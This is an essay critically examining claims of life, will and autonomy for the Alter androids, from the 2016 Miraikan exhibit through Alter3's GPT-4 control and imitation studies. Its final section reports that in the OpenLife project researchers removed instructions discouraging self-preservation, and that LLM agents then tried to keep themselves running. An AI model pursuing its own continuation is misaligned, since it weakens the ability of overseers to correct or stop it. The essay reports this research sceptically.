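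LSA still depends on the experimenters in this way, even without a reward signal, because they chose the goal when they chose what would stop the stimulus. Masumori largely accepts this, since he writes that the behaviour varies with the design of the body, the environment and the "internal reward system".

"Intention" refers to C, a number the program calculated by counting active neurons. A person who intends to pick up a cup usually has some idea of the result and corrects the movement to achieve it. C did not represent a result, and the program could replace it at the next update. The word looks especially odd in the second task, because the network could reduce the error only by changing its commands. Success therefore meant that Alter came to "intend" movements its arm could already make.

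These words are harmless as shorthand for the set-up, but they don't show that Alter wanted anything or was aware of a goal. Masumori and colleagues are more careful in their 2020 paper, where they write that such networks learn a behaviour "as if they avoid stimulation".

In his thesis, Masumori goes further and suggests that stimulation avoidance could be a primitive emotion, or the origin of an agent's capacity to like and dislike things. He also notes that inverting the STDP curve should produce an agent that seeks stimulation. A like or dislike that a programmer can reverse by changing a sign is very rudimentary, though someone who thinks animal emotions began as equally simple tendencies might not object to that. Masumori acknowledges that a link from such primitive agents to higher cognitive functions "is still missing".

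## Did Alter seem alive, and what did Ikegami claim about it?

Alter seemed alive to some people who watched it, but how many is unknown because the team doesn't appear to have published any survey of visitors. According to Worldwide Gadget, the researchers planned to gauge visitors' reactions during the exhibition and discuss their findings at a panel on the last day. The surviving evidence is mostly remarks by the makers, journalists and art juries.

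### People in the room and people watching a video

Ogawa said at the press preview that Alter "makes you think like it has life", more than any other android his group had developed, and Ishiguro made a similar remark. The exhibit opened to the public the next day, so neither could have been describing visitors' reactions. The reporter whose account Worldwide Gadget reposted also saw feelings in the robot, writing that it swung its arms "as if it were pleased to see so many people".

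The best account of the public's reaction comes from Nakazawa, the juror, who had no part in making Alter. He wrote for the Japan Media Arts Festival that large numbers of visitors watched with "unflagging enthusiasm", and he took this as evidence of lifelikeness and "a certain weird beauty". But people will watch a fountain or a log fire for a long time without thinking it is alive, and some visitors may just have been trying to work out what triggered the robot's movements.

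English-language outlets mostly found Alter creepy. Nextgov's *This Exceedingly Creepy Robot Moves on its Own* (2016) is typical. In *This nightmare-inducing robot moves on its own via a neural network* (2016), The Next Web complained of its oversized hands, "soulless eyes" and flappy arms, and wanted all of it thrown into a pit of flames. Gizmodo called it both creepy and "basically alive". In *This creepy robot is powered by a neural network*, CBS News described a "powerful illusion that it is a living being", but added that the robot couldn't think on its own. The most dismissive headline was The Verge's *This ‘self-guided’ robot is about as sentient as a wind chime*.

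Gizmodo, The Next Web, CBS News and The Verge all drew on a report in Engadget, so their articles are not independent. Their writers were probably reacting to short videos. Alter was partly meant to respond to the people around it, which it can't do for someone watching a video. CBS News, going by the video, thought its gestures were jerky and nowhere near as fluid as a human's, whereas the reporter who saw it in person thought it moved smoothly.

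People who found Alter creepy may also have found it lifelike. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to machines as they become more human-like, until the machines get close to human and suddenly seem eerie. He called this dip the uncanny valley. A writer who called Alter creepy may have felt that it was alive, or may just have disliked a mask-like face lit from above.

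Alter won awards from two juries, though these don't show how the public felt about it. The Japan Media Arts Festival gave it an Excellence Award in the Art Division of its twentieth edition. Nakazawa called the robot a "regression" because it rejected the android technology of the time, including fluent speech. He meant this as praise, and admired how it combined top-down control with bottom-up creation. In 2018 Ars Electronica, the festival of art and technology in Linz, gave Alter an Award of Distinction for interactive art, and the jury called it "a step forward in android science projects". The two judgments may be compatible, since moving away from copying human looks and speech could well be a step forward for android science.

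### "Its own freewill"

Ikegami said in 2016 that life resides in an object's movement and not in its substances, which is a stronger claim than saying that Alter seemed alive. He had by then worked with a similar idea for about a decade. In a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Masahiro Morioka in the Japanese magazine Kosmos, he recalled experiments from around 2005 in which he dripped an oily substance into alkaline water. Instead of dispersing, it formed droplets about a tenth of a millimetre across that began to move by themselves. He said the experiment came from the thought that life is, first of all, movement. The subtitle of his 2016 book with Ishiguro, 人間と機械のあいだ ("Between Human and Machine"), is a question about where the mind is.

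Ikegami's boldest statement about Alter is on a slide from a later talk: "Alter the Android uses its own freewill to interact with real people". He placed the sentence alone, without argument or data, between a slide about the 2016 robot and one introducing Alter3. It reads like a video caption. A few slides earlier, he had put a sentence about self-teaching technology next to the name of a Barbican exhibition, so he may have been borrowing publicity text in both places. He chose to show the sentence, but it is weak evidence of what he believes about free will.

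A survey could settle whether Alter seemed alive. Alter largely acted autonomously, if that means moving without a script or an operator. But moving this way doesn't show that it had a will, which would also require that it was trying to bring something about and that the outcome mattered to it in some way.

InsideHook's *This Robot Controls Its Own Movements* (2016) begins with Alter's sensors and the absence of human control, but by its second paragraph it calls Alter "a fully autonomous being" and then describes it as close to a sentient creature.

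Ogawa's interest in autonomy was more practical. The Verge reports that he told Engadget this method of control made it easy to build a robot that runs for long periods without supervision. According to Popular Science, one of the creators, whom it does not name, wanted to let robots move for themselves while still under human control. The magazine gives the example of a robot working beside a surgeon, which would need to recognize when to stop. That kind of autonomy would be useful without the robot having a will of its own.

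Ishiguro was also more cautious about robots developing by themselves. In an interview with Google Arts & Culture, he argued that human learning needs a growing body, with the hardware and software developing together, and that "installing a real learning function in a robot is very difficult". Alter's body could not grow, so by his argument, whatever its network learned at Miraikan fell short of human development.

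### The wind chime and other objections

The Verge's comparison of Alter to a wind chime is funny but only half right, because "swaying in the breeze" leaves out most of the machinery that moved the robot. Alter's oscillators kept running in an empty room, and its network changed with use. A wind chime hangs still when the air is still, and earlier wind has little effect on how it moves now.

But the headline was about sentience, and the comparison still holds there. When a machine's activity comes from inside it, as a clock's does, that is evidence that the machine is not merely reacting, but almost no evidence about whether it feels anything.

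The Mary Sue said the movement might be "random and purposeless" but still compared it to human infants "just testing out what they can do". The comparison suggests that aimless movement can seem alive, since a baby's kicking has no obvious aim either. It doesn't support the claim that Alter had a will, because people have reasons besides the kicking to think that babies have wills, such as knowing that they get hungry.

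The objection that people project life onto the robot is stronger, and the press coverage supports it. The reporter at Miraikan saw a robot that was pleased to have company. The same week, the writer at The Next Web thought Alter was fit for burning, and explained that it might shiver in a cold room "to denote feeling cold". Nothing in Alter's known design corresponds to pleasure or to feeling cold, so the observers must have supplied them.

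Projection is hardly an objection to the claim that Alter seemed alive, because an impression of life occurs in observers. The makers were trying to produce that impression. In their STARTS Prize statement, they asked visitors to watch for the moment when it emerged and to decide for themselves what that moment was like. Projection is a serious problem only if someone infers from the impression that Alter itself was alive or had a will.

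In another reply, Ikegami told Morioka that sad music is not itself sad, and that a grieving person's cells are not grieving, nor is the network they form. He asked whether sadness is then a matter of the meaning an outside observer gives. If so, projecting sadness onto a robot would not be so different from recognising it in a friend.

Ikegami is right that a whole can have a property that its parts lack, so the fact that a simulated neuron feels nothing is not enough to dismiss Alter. The rest of his analogy is weak, because music does seem to need a listener, whereas a person grieving alone in a locked room is sad even if nobody is there to interpret the sadness. Ikegami would have to show that Alter is more like the grieving person than the music, but he asked his question as if there were little difference between the two.

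Popular Science suggested that the spotlight, the dark and the groaning instrument might have made Alter frightening. Ikegami doesn't seem to have responded. The Next Web's writer blamed the hands, eyes and arms and never mentioned the room, which is some evidence against the suggestion. But Miraikan could have tested it in an afternoon by turning on the lights and switching off the sound for every other group of visitors.

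### When visitors copied the robot

In the team's later work, Alter3 imitated whoever stood in front of it at the NRW-Forum in Düsseldorf between 26 April and 4 May 2019. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami report the results in *Personogenesis*. Their goal was to observe personogenesis, by which they mean the process through which an agent "acquires free will to act out of its own volition".

Alter3 had a camera in each eye. Its software located the person's head, shoulders, elbows and wrists in the image and converted their positions into commands for the robot's 43 axes. It also stored 50 movements, each lasting three seconds. Before the robot moved, the software simulated how the planned movement would look and compared this with the camera images. If the two differed too much, the robot stopped copying and replayed the stored movement whose visual pattern came closest. When the software had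 detected nobody for 100 frames, the robot replayed stored movements at random.

The spiking neural network, which had supplied the commands for Alter's arms in the museum learning experiments, now contributed only a tenth of each final command. The other nine tenths came from imitation or memory. If copying a visitor called for position 200 on an axis and the network's output was 100, the robot received 190. The researchers describe the network as a source of noise for disturbing the memories.

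Small disturbances added up, though, because the robot stored each altered movement as a new memory. After one replay, 90% of the original command remained, and after seven successive replays, only about 48% (0.9⁷). The researchers saw this kind of drift. When few people were around, Alter3's movements became fairly static, and the network's own activity gradually replaced its memories of visitors.

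To find out who was following whom, they calculated transfer entropy, which measures how much one series of movements helps to predict another. For the flow from a person J to a robot I, the usual form is:

TE(J→I) = Σ p(iₜ₊₁, iₜ, jₜ) log [p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, jₜ) / p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ)]

Here iₜ₊₁ is the robot's next movement, and iₜ and jₜ are the recent movements of the robot and the person, covering three time steps in this study. If the robot's past movements predict its next one just as well without the person's, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the measured information flow from the person to the robot is zero.

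They made six runs of four to five hours each. While Alter3 was copying people directly, more information flowed from people to the robot than the reverse (p = 0.0025). When it drew on memory with somebody in front of it, more flowed from the robot to people (p = 0.0227). Both values are consistent with one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. The two-sided equivalents would be about 0.005 and 0.045, so the reversal, the more interesting result, would be only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

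The researchers conclude that people tended to imitate Alter3 when it failed to imitate them. That is plausible, but transfer entropy can't distinguish imitation from other kinds of influence. A visitor who pulled back whenever the robot lunged would also have produced an information flow from robot to person. The organisers had told visitors that Alter3 could imitate people, so visitors may have started copying the robot when it stopped copying them because they thought imitation was the purpose of the interaction.

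Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami call this "spontaneous switching of roles" a necessary condition of personogenesis. Even if they are right, it may be far from sufficient. The robot's part in the switch was also a programmed rule to stop copying when the error got too large. Any spontaneous decision to start copying was the visitor's. The study is better evidence that people will treat Alter3 as a partner than that the robot had begun to acquire free will.

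They also suggest that different personalities emerged, because the patterns of movement differed between runs. But different people had visited on different days, and a video recorder in the same room would also have recorded different things, so the difference alone doesn't show that Alter developed personalities.

Ikegami's slides describe imitation games that his team had Alter3 play with people, with its predecessor Alter2 and with its own reflection. In front of the mirror, it settled almost at once into a pose with its hands down. The two robots could not copy each other perfectly because their bodies differed, and this kept disrupting any fixed pose. Alter3's movements varied most when it played with people. Ikegami concluded that "Minds are contagious" and that a mind can be copied from person to robot.

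This changes his answer to the objection about projection. In 2016 he located life in the moving object. In these slides, and in a 2021 article for the Japanese Cognitive Science Society's journal, he treats interaction with people as essential, so what they bring to the robot is no longer a problem for his view. The new position is also hard to reconcile with the slide about free will, because if Alter3 catches its mind from the people around it, it is unclear in what sense its will is its own.

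### Alter3 learns to talk

In 2023 the team connected Alter3 to GPT-4. A user typed an instruction such as "take a selfie", and GPT-4 expanded it into about ten lines describing an exaggerated performance. Given a second prompt, it then turned each line into code for the joints. The robot's gestures now came from a description of what they were meant to express, a large change from the earlier network, which had no representation of meaning.

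The 2025 version of *From Text to Motion* reports the closest thing to a viewer survey in the published work on the series. Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami asked 124 people online to watch videos of nine movements and rate, from 1 to 5, how adequately each expressed the action. Taking a selfie scored 2.7, pretending to be a ghost 3.4, and an embarrassing mix-up over popcorn in a cinema 3.9. Playing metal music scored 4.2 after people had used words to correct the robot's arm position. All scored higher than random movements with invented labels.

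The team tested whether viewers could recognise the action, so the results are not evidence for the 2016 claim. A good mime of drinking tea would score well even if it looked entirely mechanical. The team could have used the same method to test life-likeness, with the random movements as the comparison, but didn't.

They did write about autonomy and consciousness. They call GPT-4 "non-autonomous" and describe Alter3's emotional displays as programmed reactions, not genuine emotions. Yet they also describe the robot as acting spontaneously when it was shown an untidy room and, without being told to tidy up, waved its arms as if to clear away the cables. However, their example of the prompts used with these images includes an instruction to describe the action "you want to take", so it is less surprising that the model's answer expressed a want.

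They also propose that subjective experience might arise when an embodied system's predictions keep failing. But the proposal depends on the system's "experience" of those failures and its "felt sense of surprise", so it assumes the subjective experience it was supposed to explain. A robot arm that misses its target has made an error, but it is an open question whether anything feels that error.

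By 2025 Alter3 could hold a conversation. Ikegami and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels showed it at the Venice Architecture Biennale in an installation called *Am I a Strange Loop?*. According to La Biennale di Venezia's *Am I a Strange Loop?* (2025), they asked whether such a robot can become self-aware, and hypothesised that self-awareness arises when the robot's outputs feed back into its inputs. In an announcement of related events, Ca' Foscari University of Venice (2025) reported that visitors had "great fun" talking with it. Robophilosophy's *Alter3 in Venice* (2025) called the robot impressive but rejected the idea that a language model could give it consciousness.

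The Venice visitors' reactions can't support the original claim about movement, because a visitor who felt that somebody was there could have been responding to the conversation. The makers of the first Alter had left out speech so that people would pay attention to how it moved.

*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot ran more than 20 small programs at the same time, many of them using language models, with a shared memory. One program summarised recent events, another wrote an autobiography from the last 20 memories, and three called Magi exchanged messages with each other so that the robot would do more than react to visitors. During a recording of about 14 hours, several of the programs switched themselves on and off depending on what was in the memory.

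Maruyama and colleagues say that Alter3's true self "is not given but emerges from memories", and they report emerging personality traits, such as those of Magi B, which found thinking tiresome and suggested juggling flaming torches to keep people's attention. However, a prompt in their appendix describes a Magi as one of the agents "that make up the consciousness" and its personality as "very dark and pessimistic". The pessimism was therefore part of the instructions, though the torch suggestion may have been unexpected.

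### Automation and autonomy

Ikegami's most recent work uses agents without bodies. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes six software agents that ran on language models for about twelve weeks, with internet access and a limited budget. Each call to a model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

They use the project to distinguish most current AI from artificial life. Coding assistants and similar agents, they write, perform "sophisticated automation, not autonomy", because people set their tasks and judge the results. An autonomous agent would act to keep itself going, and things would be good or bad for it depending on whether they helped it do so.

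The Alter robots were never meant to automate anyone's work. Alter2 conducted an orchestra and sang in Keiichiro Shibuya's android opera *Scary Beauty* at Miraikan in July 2018, and *Takashi IKEGAMI CV2023* (Ikegami, 2023) lists another Excellence Award, in 2022, for *ALTER the Android KAGURA*. Ikegami told Morioka that neither his research nor his art aims at a punchline, and that running a dry, mechanical program might turn up forms of life that people would miss because of their biases. Expression was a reasonable use for a robot with no task, but having no task didn't mean the robot had a purpose of its own.

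By the standard in *OpenLife*, the 2016 Alter was not autonomous. Its compressor and computer kept running whatever its arms did, and no gesture could lengthen or shorten the time the robot lasted. Morioka had made a similar point to Ikegami in 2023, citing the biologist Francisco Varela's view that computers differ from living things because they have no vulnerability at their core.

The new agents have at least an artificial version of that vulnerability, though the researchers wrote the rule that counts an empty budget as death. People also still created the agents' accounts and repaired their failures. Masumori and colleagues removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, so the agents' efforts to survive were not entirely spontaneous. The researchers do not claim to have realised artificial life or full autonomy, a much more cautious position than the one on the slide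 about Alter's free will.
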